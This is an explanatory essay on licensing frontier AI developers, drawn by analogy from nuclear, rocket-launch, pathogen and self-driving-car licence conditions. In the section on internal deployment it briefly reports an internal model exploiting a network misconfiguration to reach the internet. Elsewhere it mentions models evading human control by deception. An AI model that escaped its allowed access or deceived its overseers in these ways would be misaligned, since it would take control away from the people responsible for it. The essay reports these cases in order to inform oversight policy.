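# Safety duties as licence conditions for developers of AI and other high-impact technologies

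## What a licence is and how it carries safety duties

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that is unlawful without it. Governments license activities that they want to allow but consider too risky to leave unregulated, such as running a nuclear reactor, launching a rocket, working with dangerous pathogens or putting driverless cars on public roads. The legislature prohibits the activity and empowers an authority to grant exceptions. The authority can attach duties to each exception, called licence conditions, which bind the licence holder (the licensee) for as long as the activity continues. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed requiring such licences for developers of the most capable AI models.

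British nuclear law is a clear example of this structure. Under section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, no person may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor unless the authority has granted a licence for that site and the licence is in force. Anyone who does so without one commits an offence, even if the reactor runs well and nobody is harmed, and faces up to two years in prison in England and Wales.

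In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit, their term that includes licences, by a six-part test: a statute authorises it, an administrative agency grants it, the agency has discretion over the grant, courts can review the grant, it gives positive permission, and it allows an act the statute would otherwise prohibit. The document's name doesn't matter, which makes the test useful because the names vary so much. The definition of "license" in the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, includes certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and even statutory exemptions.

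Permits also vary in how much they require of applicants. Biber and Ruhl call a permit general if the agency allows a whole class of activity in advance and steps in only if it sees cause. Under a specific permit, each applicant must wait for a decision on its own case. They think the choice should depend on how much harm the activity could do and how much the paperwork costs, so general permits suit activities whose individual risks are small. Most proposals to license AI developers are closer to specific permits.

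The law professor Richard Epstein has criticised this broad discretion, calling the permit power "a complete inversion" of the proper distribution of power in a legal system. According to the abstract of the full-length *The Permit Power Revisited*, he also called it a "racket" for administrative abuse. A licence can protect incumbents as well as the public. Biber and Ruhl, who accept that the permit power is enormous, point out that the cost of getting a permit is largely fixed, so it weighs most on small firms, while a company that already holds one can renew it cheaply.

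### Neighbouring instruments

Five other instruments are easy to confuse with a licence.

- Registration puts a company on an official list, and nobody decides whether it may proceed. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill of July 2026, would create the first federal registry of large AI developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.
- Notification obliges a company to tell the authority what it is about to do. Under the "notice of intent" systems that Biber and Ruhl describe, the company files its notice and starts work unless the agency moves to halt it.
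- Certification is a statement by some competent body that a product or company meets a standard. An AI developer might pay an auditor to confirm that it follows a voluntary safety standard, and could lawfully sell its models without the certificate.
- Product approval clears a particular thing for the market. A drug company may sell a new medicine only after that medicine has passed its tests, and *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed design for the same treatment of advanced AI models.
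- A contract with government binds a company because the company signed it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

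These categories overlap, so a scheme is best classified by what happens to someone who carries on without the permission. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before it can fly, which makes that certificate a licence in substance. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must "register" with the US government, but they must also pass security checks and admit inspectors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses both as precedents for licensing AI development. Product approval usually passes the six-part test too, but it covers a particular product, so approval of one drug doesn't show whether its maker is fit to produce the next.

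### Three kinds of condition

Applicants must meet some conditions before they can get a licence. *Legal Framework of Nuclear Power*, a briefing from the IET, the British engineering institution, describes how the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) first assesses whether an applicant's organisation is capable and has enough resources for the installation it plans, and then looks at the site. Parliament wrote a few of these requirements into the Act: only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site licence, and the regulator must consult the environmental authority before granting one. ONR sets most of the rest by deciding what applicants must demonstrate. An applicant that cannot meet such a condition gets no licence, but it breaks no law unless it starts work anyway.

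Once the licence is in force, the licensee must meet continuing conditions. The Act requires the regulator to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and lets it add, vary or revoke conditions at any time afterwards. According to ONR's *Nuclear site licensing*, every site has the same 36 standard conditions, which cover everything from design to decommissioning. Many of them require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for some task, such as training staff or producing a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its use). The licensee therefore writes much of the detail, but the legal force comes from the regulator's condition. If a condition is breached, the licensee and any person with duties on the site who committed the breach are guilty of a crime, and the regulator can also revoke the licence.

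American reactor licences take many of their continuing duties from a list in the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most paragraphs of that list, NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, are conditions of every operating licence for a power reactor, so the regulator writes each duty only once. ONR's standard set of conditions works in much the same way in practice, but each British site still has its own licence, to which ONR can add extra conditions.

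Conditions of the last kind take effect only when an event triggers them. The British Act allows conditions on preparing for an accident and on the measures to take when one happens. The regulator writes these into the same licence as the continuing conditions, so they carry the same penalties. The end of the licence can also be a trigger. After a licence is revoked or surrendered, the regulator may direct the former licensee to prevent, or give warning of, injury from radiation that remains on the site.

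### What an AI licence would apply to

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues include danger in their definition, counting models that could be capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety, whether or not anyone has yet found those capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, calls the term a moving benchmark. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading developers, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also working on such models.

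A developer trains a model in a data centre. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that the developer gathers thousands of specialised chips and starts with a structure full of random numbers. During training, the numbers change as the system works through enormous amounts of data, until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, the model. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

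Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how reliably it stays under control. It includes red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers can evaluate a model during training, before release and after release. Smith thought in early 2024 that they had to do so at all three stages, because even leading companies kept finding new capabilities in models they had already deployed.

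Deployment comes in two forms that the law may need to treat separately. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model within the company, for instance to write the company's code, before or without a public release. Public release usually means access through an app or a programming interface, with the weights still on the developer's servers. Some developers publish the weights too, after which anyone can download and alter the model. Revoking the developer's licence at that point would change very little. Even if the model was unreleased, a developer that lost its licence would still hold the weights, much as a closed reactor site still holds radioactive material.

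Most of these proposals aim to prevent rare but very large harms. Anderljung and colleagues give as examples a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one with catastrophic offensive cyber capabilities, and one that evades human control by deception. CSIS found that American state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the European Union also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) excludes from catastrophic risk the risk from information that a model outputs if people could find much the same information publicly elsewhere.

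### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. He suggested that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). He also went further, saying he would form a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could "take that license away". Such an agency would have continuing power over a company, whereas the first proposal could mean little more than a test for each model.

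Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* was less enthusiastic. What Biber and Ruhl had written about incumbents gave reason for suspicion, since a leading company was proposing a barrier to later entrants. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it does make the company's support weak evidence for it. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also testified for a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before deployment, which is better evidence that the idea had broad support.

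The fullest argument came in July, from Anderljung and 23 co-authors at universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (not all of whom endorsed every claim). They compared three ways of making developers follow safety standards. Voluntary certification would help build expertise but would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority with power to fine would be stricter, but it would punish breaches after they happened, whereas a licence would let the government check a developer's compliance before allowing it to proceed.

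Anderljung and colleagues then asked which step should need the licence. A licence for wide deployment has the closest parallels in other fields, especially drug regulation, but they thought it might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and some models may never be meant for the public. A development licence could require developers to protect models against theft and to assess the risks before each new training run.

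One reply, which Smith makes, is that the authority could refuse a deployment licence to any developer that had trained its model unsafely. This gives a company that plans to sell its model a good reason to take care during training, but it does nothing about a model that has already been stolen or a company that never applies for a licence. On this point the case for licensing development seems stronger, at least for models that are dangerous before release.

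Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried about rules becoming fixed too early and about regulators knowing less than the companies they supervise.

In September Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body and makes a licence depend on having programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Risk management and data governance are continuing duties, while testing is due before each release and incident reports only when something has gone wrong. The framework covers general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would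 have to "register", and registration would come with "licensing requirements", but the text lacks the most important element of a licence, an express ban on developing a model without one.

Congress did not enact the framework. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023, and the senators had shifted their attention from safety towards competition with China.

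As of December 2026, several AI safety bills are before Congress, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported on 3 December. The US executive branch has in effect approved some AI releases without a licensing statute. California, New York and the European Union impose safety duties on frontier AI developers through ordinary law, without requiring a licence.

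## Safety conditions in nuclear, launch, pathogen and automated-vehicle licences

Over decades, regulators in older industries have settled on very different ways to phrase safety duties. A British nuclear operator must write adequate safety arrangements and follow them. An American rocket company must keep the expected number of casualties below a fixed figure. A laboratory that works with anthrax must keep unapproved people away from it. These differences come largely from how well each regulator understands the hazard, and understanding the hazard is also the main difficulty in licensing AI developers.

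### British nuclear sites

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the 36 standard conditions in about twenty pages, and 18 of them require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some task. A licensee is therefore in breach if its written procedures are inadequate or if its staff do not follow them.

Two more paragraphs usually follow the phrase. The licensee must submit for approval any parts of its arrangements that ONR specifies, and it may not alter an approved part without a fresh approval. ONR can therefore leave most of the arrangements to the company and control changes to the parts it considers most important. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes most of the conditions as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting", so that each licensee can fit its arrangements to its own hazards. One set of conditions can therefore cover the Sizewell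 B power station, the submarine dockyard at Devonport and a repository for low-level waste.

The conditions also give ONR several powers over what happens on the site, of which four do most of the work.

| Power | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The licensee may not take a step until ONR agrees | Restarting a plant that ONR has ordered to shut down |
| Approval | ONR accepts a document, which the licensee then may not change alone | An operating rule |
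| Direction | ONR orders the licensee to do something or to stop | Halting a modification |
| Specification | ONR decides where an optional requirement applies | Choosing which stages of construction need consent |

Many of these powers have no effect until ONR uses them. The construction condition, for instance, requires the licensee to wait for consent between stages only "where ONR so specifies". ONR can therefore supervise one project much more closely than another without rewriting either licence.

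Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every phase from design to decommissioning, and to give ONR copies of any it requests. Condition 15 adds periodic review, because a safety case written when a plant was new may no longer fit the plant as it ages.

Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must show that the operation is safe and identify the limits on which that conclusion depends. The condition calls these limits operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. If a safety case assumes that a tank never exceeds a certain temperature, that temperature becomes a legal limit, even though no official chose it. A company therefore can't make an optimistic assumption to get its case accepted and then ignore it in daily work.

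Condition 22 controls modifications and experiments at the plant. "Modification" is defined very broadly and includes repairs, replacements, new processes and changes to the safety case itself. The licensee must classify each proposal by its safety significance. Without this classification the condition would be unworkable, since replacing a valve would need the same scrutiny as redesigning a cooling system. The licensee must also document why the proposal is safe and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. ONR can make any stage a hold point, which the licensee may not pass without consent, and can order the work to stop.

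ONR also uses hold points during construction, typically before the first structural concrete for a building important to nuclear safety, before fuel arrives and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. These later controls allow ONR to grant the licence before the company has finished the safety report for construction. ONR sees an advantage in licensing early because the company then develops its site and arrangements under regulation.

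Condition 7 requires the licensee to have arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. It covers incidents that other conditions name, those that ONR specifies and those that the licensee considers it necessary to include. Under another condition, a supervisor who notices any sign that an operation's safety may be affected must tell the licensee at once, even if nobody has been hurt. The licensee must act and then handle the matter under condition 7.

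Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires the licensee to maintain adequate money and staff for safe operation and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The licensee must classify and justify such changes much as it would an engineering modification, and ONR can halt them. A plan to cut maintenance staff could therefore need a written safety justification. ONR's guidance describes the licensee as the "controlling mind", free of undue interference from its parent company. Licensees must also report any change of 5% or more in their ownership within ten days of learning of it.

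Some licence conditions do not explicitly require the licensee to make arrangements. Condition 26, for example, forbids operations that may affect safety unless suitably qualified and experienced people control and supervise them. ONR still tells its inspectors to examine the licensee's arrangements for meeting such conditions, because a company could hardly be sure of complying without them.

The weakness of this approach is the paperwork it produces. In June 2026 ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance for inspectors, meant to help return safety cases to "practical, operational documents" that people use to run a plant, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". ONR was in effect admitting that some safety cases had become paperwork for the regulator. Site operators had already promised to simplify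 theirs, and ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the date for the new methods to be fully in place. The reform doesn't depend on new licence conditions, because a short safety case can be as "adequate" as a long one, and the regulator can change its view of what is adequate without a change to the legal text.

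### American reactors

An American reactor licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which the plant may run. Under section 50.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations, the applicant derives these specifications from its own safety analysis and proposes them to the NRC, which can add others (eCFR, *Technical specifications*, as of July 2026).

Safety limits are at the top. They apply to important process variables such as pressure, and protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. In an example from the NRC, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, so the NRC makes that the limit. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and find the cause, and may not restart until the NRC authorises it. The licensee must also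 choose settings for automatic protective devices so that they correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.

Limiting conditions for operation set the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may safely run. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, an explainer from an American advocacy group, illustrates them with emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The reactor might be allowed to run indefinitely with two or more generators available, but for only seven days with one. With none, the operator would have to shut it down within 12 hours.

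Surveillance requirements set the tests that show whether a generator is available, how often to run them, and what counts as a pass. The remaining categories cover design features that would affect safety if altered, and administrative matters such as management, record-keeping and audits.

As the generator example shows, operators and inspectors can use such conditions under pressure because the operator and the NRC have agreed in advance which equipment matters, how long the plant can operate without it and what happens when that time runs out. When a generator fails, they do not have to argue about whether the fault is serious enough to justify losing a day's revenue.

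To write a condition like this, the regulator needs to know a great deal about how the plant can fail. Section 50.36 has four criteria for deciding which items need a limiting condition. One covers instruments that detect significant damage to the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant. Two others refer to design basis accidents, which designers must assume could happen and show that the plant can withstand. The last covers equipment that decades of operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to safety.

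The NRC is rewriting much of its licensing process. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal in July 2026, and in October the NRC issued a final rule that makes it easier to reuse earlier federal authorisations of demonstration reactors. The basic form of these conditions has so far stayed the same. The eCFR text of Part 53, the NRC's alternative rules for new reactors, has limiting conditions and surveillance requirements in almost the same words.

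### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States under Part 450 of its regulations. Part 450 puts numbers on the acceptable risk to the public, and an operator may begin a flight only if it meets all of them. The main limits, in the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Safety criteria*, are these:

- Collective risk to the public may not exceed 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or one casualty in every 10,000 such launches on average.
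- Individual risk may not exceed a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty, for any member of the public.
- People working at neighbouring launch operations may face somewhat more: 0.0002 expected casualties collectively and a chance of one in 100,000 individually.

The calculation includes falling debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. Separate limits apply to aircraft and to critical assets such as national security facilities.

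A much simplified example shows how the collective limit works. Suppose a rocket has a 0.01 probability of failing over a region with 10 people per square kilometre. Suppose also that its debris would injure or kill anyone within a total area of 0.001 square kilometres, about the size of four tennis courts. This is the casualty area. The expected number of casualties is the product of the three figures:

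0.01 × 0.001 km² × 10 people per km² = 0.0001

The launch only just meets the limit. If the region had 20 people per square kilometre, the operator would need a route over fewer people, a more reliable rocket or a smaller casualty area. A real analysis adds up many such products to cover different failures, moments of flight and populated places.

The individual limit can rule out a launch that meets the collective limit. If the debris is equally likely to fall anywhere in a region of 10 square kilometres, the 100 people who live there each face a risk of one in a million, which is allowed. If it always falls within a single square kilometre with 10 residents, the expected number of casualties is still 0.0001, but each resident faces a risk of one in 100,000. This is ten times the individual limit, so the launch can't go ahead.

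Part 450 also protects against rare accidents with many victims, through a calculation of expected casualties that assumes the failure has already happened. An operator therefore can't lower the result merely by estimating that its rocket seldom fails. In the example, the expected casualties would be 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. This exceeds the threshold of 0.001, so the operator would have to be able to abort the flight or satisfy the FAA that the rocket has sufficient demonstrated reliability.

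The operator does these calculations itself and has an obvious reason to be optimistic, so Part 450 requires statistically valid methods whose results match the evidence from past accidents and tests or are more cautious. Each launch must have a safety official with authority to examine the whole operation and direct access to the mission director, who must ensure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. After a flight, the operator must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. Without these duties, an operator could appear to meet a numerical limit by choosing convenient inputs.

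The rules have been under revision since August 2025, when an executive order required the Transportation Secretary to reconsider Part 450. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Part 450, which replaced four older rules, would now govern all launch and reentry licensing. In July the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 other laws for space licences. In October the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* described plans for electronic applications and fewer duplicate analyses.

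The FAA made three more proposals on 9 November, with comments due by 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). As described, none would alter the collective or individual limits. A broader overhaul should come in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026).

One of the November proposals shows that a numerical condition can still be unclear about what it measures. Part 450 requires operators to set flight limits that keep conditional expected casualties at or below 0.01 when a rocket leaves its planned path. Some applicants thought this meant one calculation for flights that the operator aborts and another for flights that stray, while others counted only one of the two outcomes. FAA guidance did not resolve this, according to Jspace News, so the agency now proposes to ask for a single average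 that covers both.

### Dangerous pathogens

The American rules for dangerous pathogens control who has access to the material, where it is and what people do with it, but they set no overall risk limit like the FAA's. The government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent programme together. Under the health regulations, 42 CFR Part 73, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies.

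The certificate covers only one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings) and specific agents and activities, for at most three years. A laboratory must have its registration amended before it adds an agent or begins a different kind of work. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval before some experiments, such as deliberately making an agent resistant to drugs that doctors rely on to treat it.

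Each registered organisation must name a government-approved responsible official with the authority and duty to make it comply. The official must be physically present at the site often enough to ensure compliance and respond to incidents, and must have every registered space inspected at least once a year. If the official leaves, the organisation can keep the agents only if another approved person holds the post. This gives inspectors a specific person to question and prevents a university from dividing responsibility among its departments until nobody is accountable.

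Everyone with access to the agents also needs approval, which requires a security risk assessment by the FBI and lasts at most three years. The assessment checks for legal bars such as certain criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it, because a clean record is weak evidence of someone's current state of mind.

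Government inspectors may arrive without notice and copy records. A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a written report within seven days. It must also base its security plan on a risk assessment of its own site and test the plan with drills every year, which partly resembles the British approach.

Registration, background checks and locked rooms work only on material that people recognise as dangerous. In 2015 the US Defense Department found that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years sent other laboratories live anthrax spores that its staff believed they had killed. The rules do not cover dead spores, so the laboratory had made the shipments without the controls required for live ones. The failure lay in a laboratory procedure, and in 2017 the government amended the regulations to require validated methods for inactivating agents.

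### Automated vehicles

Automated vehicles resemble AI models more than reactors or pathogens do, because they operate among the public and their behaviour depends on software that the developer keeps changing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles deals with this in stages, issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment, which means public use outside a test programme. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission.

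The conditions depend on whether the vehicle has a human driver. In the first stage, the company must train its test drivers, who must be ready to take over at once. Once the vehicle runs without a driver, the company needs a communication link to it and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with it. At every stage, the company must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. Testers must report collisions to the department within ten days.

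A deployment permit depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive itself. The company specifies the roads, speeds, weather and areas, and certifies that the vehicle can't drive itself outside them. Like a British operating rule, this limit is based on the developer's claims about where its system is safe. The regulator can enforce it without understanding the software, because anyone can see whether a car licensed only for dry city streets is driving on a motorway in snow.

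Measuring safety within those limits has been harder. California has required testing companies to report how often a vehicle's automated system disengages or a test driver takes over. But that figure depends heavily on how cautious the drivers and how difficult the roads are, so a company can improve it by choosing easier streets. The department began rewriting its regulations in April 2025, proposing to admit heavy trucks and collect more data. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law with no human driver to ticket.

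Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the desired level of safety. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". Ministers must also publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because this standard is a comparison with human drivers, the regulator doesn't need to choose an acceptable number of deaths, but it must work out how a careful and competent driver would have done on the same roads.

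Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator also has duties. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information.

Most of this system is not yet in place. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would bring forward permits for small pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

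### Applying these conditions to AI

Nobody has a list of accidents for frontier models comparable to the NRC's for reactors. Anderljung and colleagues named several catastrophic outcomes, but a reactor's safety analysis follows an accident step by step, from a broken pipe to a possible radioactive release, and identifies the equipment that would interrupt it. AI developers can't yet do this reliably for a model whose capabilities they may still be discovering after release. But they do understand some of the systems around the model. A licence could require a developer to restrict access within a set number of hours if its misuse monitoring fails, much as a reactor operator has a fixed time to repair a generator.

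The FAA's casualty limit would be harder to copy for AI. Launch operators can work out where debris will fall and how many people live there, and they can compare their methods with past accidents. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might depend on the choices of a criminal or on behaviour that the developer never saw in testing, and there is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. If a licence limited the risk to one in 10,000 per model, regulators would have no good way to check the figure a developer produced. Even for the British comparison with a careful driver, regulators can use a very large record of human driving.

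The conditional calculation for launches looks more useful. An AI regulator could require developers to assume that a safeguard has failed and then assess how much harm the model could do. Developers would have to test the model with its refusals disabled, however rarely they expect users to get past them. The result would still be uncertain, but it wouldn't depend on an untestable estimate of the safeguard's reliability.

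Nuclear and pathogen licences also rely on fixed places. ONR has a plan showing the site boundary, and a select agent certificate covers identified rooms. A thief can copy model weights without removing the original file, so fences and stock checks protect them much less well than they protect plutonium. Until the developer publishes the weights, however, they are stored on computers that particular people can access. A regulator could reasonably approve those people, require a responsible official and carry out unannounced inspections, but these measures wouldn't help once anyone can download the weights.

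The duties that carry over best to AI don't require the regulator to predict the accident. A developer can classify changes to its models by safety significance, report warning signs before a disaster happens, and justify a cut to its safety staff before making it. A regulator can set hold points before the riskiest steps.

Borrowing the word "adequate" is riskier. When ONR judges whether a licensee has reduced its risks far enough, it can draw on approved codes, its own technical guidance and the "relevant good practice" that the industry has built up since licensing began in the early 1960s. A new AI regulator would have little of this. In its first years it would probably have to take its idea of adequate arrangements from the developers it was meant to judge, unless it hired enough experts to form its own.

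## Deciding who needs a licence and for which step

A legislature that wants to license AI developers must first decide what to prohibit without a licence. It can bar certain companies from operating, bar anyone from training or releasing certain models, or bar particular activities such as very large training runs. It must also choose when a developer has to stop and wait for the authority's approval, and a threshold below which nobody needs to apply.

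### The company, the model or the activity

A company licence lets the authority judge a developer as a whole, including its security, staff and management. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), argues for aiming regulation at large AI companies because many of the dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a serious risk by combining a powerful autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it.

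Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change this way after they leave the factory, which is one reason drug regulators can concentrate on the product. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to licensing. They consider a range of possible duties for large developers, from simple disclosure to operating licences like those of nuclear plants.

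With a model licence, the authority examines the system that people will use. *Certified Safe* takes this approach, modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft types. It is hard to decide what counts as a new model, because developers constantly retrain existing models, combine them and add software that lets them use tools. If every adjustment needed approval, the regulator would be overwhelmed, but if only models trained from scratch did, a developer could keep upgrading an approved model without further approval. A company licence largely avoids this problem, because it can require the developer to report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever the developer calls the result.

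An activity licence covers one step, regardless of who carries it out. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would create separate licences for training large models, running large data centres and building applications on licensed models. A company that only rents out chips would need a licence for its data centre but wouldn't have to justify its customers' models.

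### Where to put the gate

Companies can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before they release it, which is why Anderljung and colleagues favoured a licence for development. *Certified Safe* goes further and divides a project into five phases, with a regulator controlling the passage from each phase to the next. There are four gates before the model goes into use:

1. At the planning stage, the developer reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 FLOP normally leave the process here.
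2. Before training, the developer needs an authorisation based on the model's design, the training timetable, the security of the data centres and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
3. By the end of training, the developer and the regulator must have settled the safety requirements and the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
4. Before deployment, the regulator decides whether the model has passed, and lists the settings in which the developer may use it. Any other deployment is unlawful.

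The forecast makes the second gate much more useful, because without it the regulator would be approving a model that nobody has seen. If the model did better than forecast, the regulator could demand tighter security. If it matched the best existing models a third of the way through training, the regulator could stop the run.

If developers needed a licence only for public release, they would still be free to use an unlicensed model inside the company. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards.

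Lorica is generally wary of new regulation, but he thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to make developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. He doubts a developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model for its own research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to training systems. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model to find out whether it was safe for engineers to use.

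*Certified Safe* lists internal use among the settings that need approval at the fourth gate, but rates covert internal deployment among the scheme's hardest problems. A developer could copy a model after a properly supervised training run and secretly give the copy to its engineers. Inspectors would probably need a whistleblower to find out. The law would also have to distinguish use from testing, because a developer can't evaluate a model without running it. One workable rule would allow tests in an isolated environment and require permission before the model gets access to the company's code, research tools or training systems.

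### Measuring training compute

Training compute is a popular threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. Neither measure created a licence, but ControlAI and *Certified Safe* use the same two figures.

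Engineers commonly estimate the compute for a language model like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text that it learns from, each a word or part of one. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes:

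6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This model is over both thresholds. But many models use only some of their parameters for any given token. If a model of the same total size used 200 billion parameters at a time, only those active parameters would enter the calculation:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer would now need no licence under a 10^26 threshold, although the model has as many parameters as the first and was trained on as much text. It may be less capable, but nobody could infer from the calculation that it is only a fifth as dangerous.

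Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can further reduce the compute needed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume it can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. With the full saving, a developer could match the second model using 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the European threshold. They also recommend counting fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, and adjusting for the 20–76% of compute that developers can save by enlarging an existing model instead of starting again.

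Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* describes a stricter rule, which counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the preparation of its data. This would cover distillation, but it could be almost impossible to apply, because text from the web now includes the output of many AI models and no developer could trace the computations behind all of it.

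Reinforcement learning has also weakened the measure. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that when governments first proposed compute thresholds, developers were thought to use about 99% of training compute on pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers estimated that the later stages used 10–20%, and they expected the share to grow. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 and trained with reinforcement learning, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training compute was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

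A law could count the later stages too, but lawmakers would then have to decide whether to include the compute a developer used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to arrange their training accordingly.

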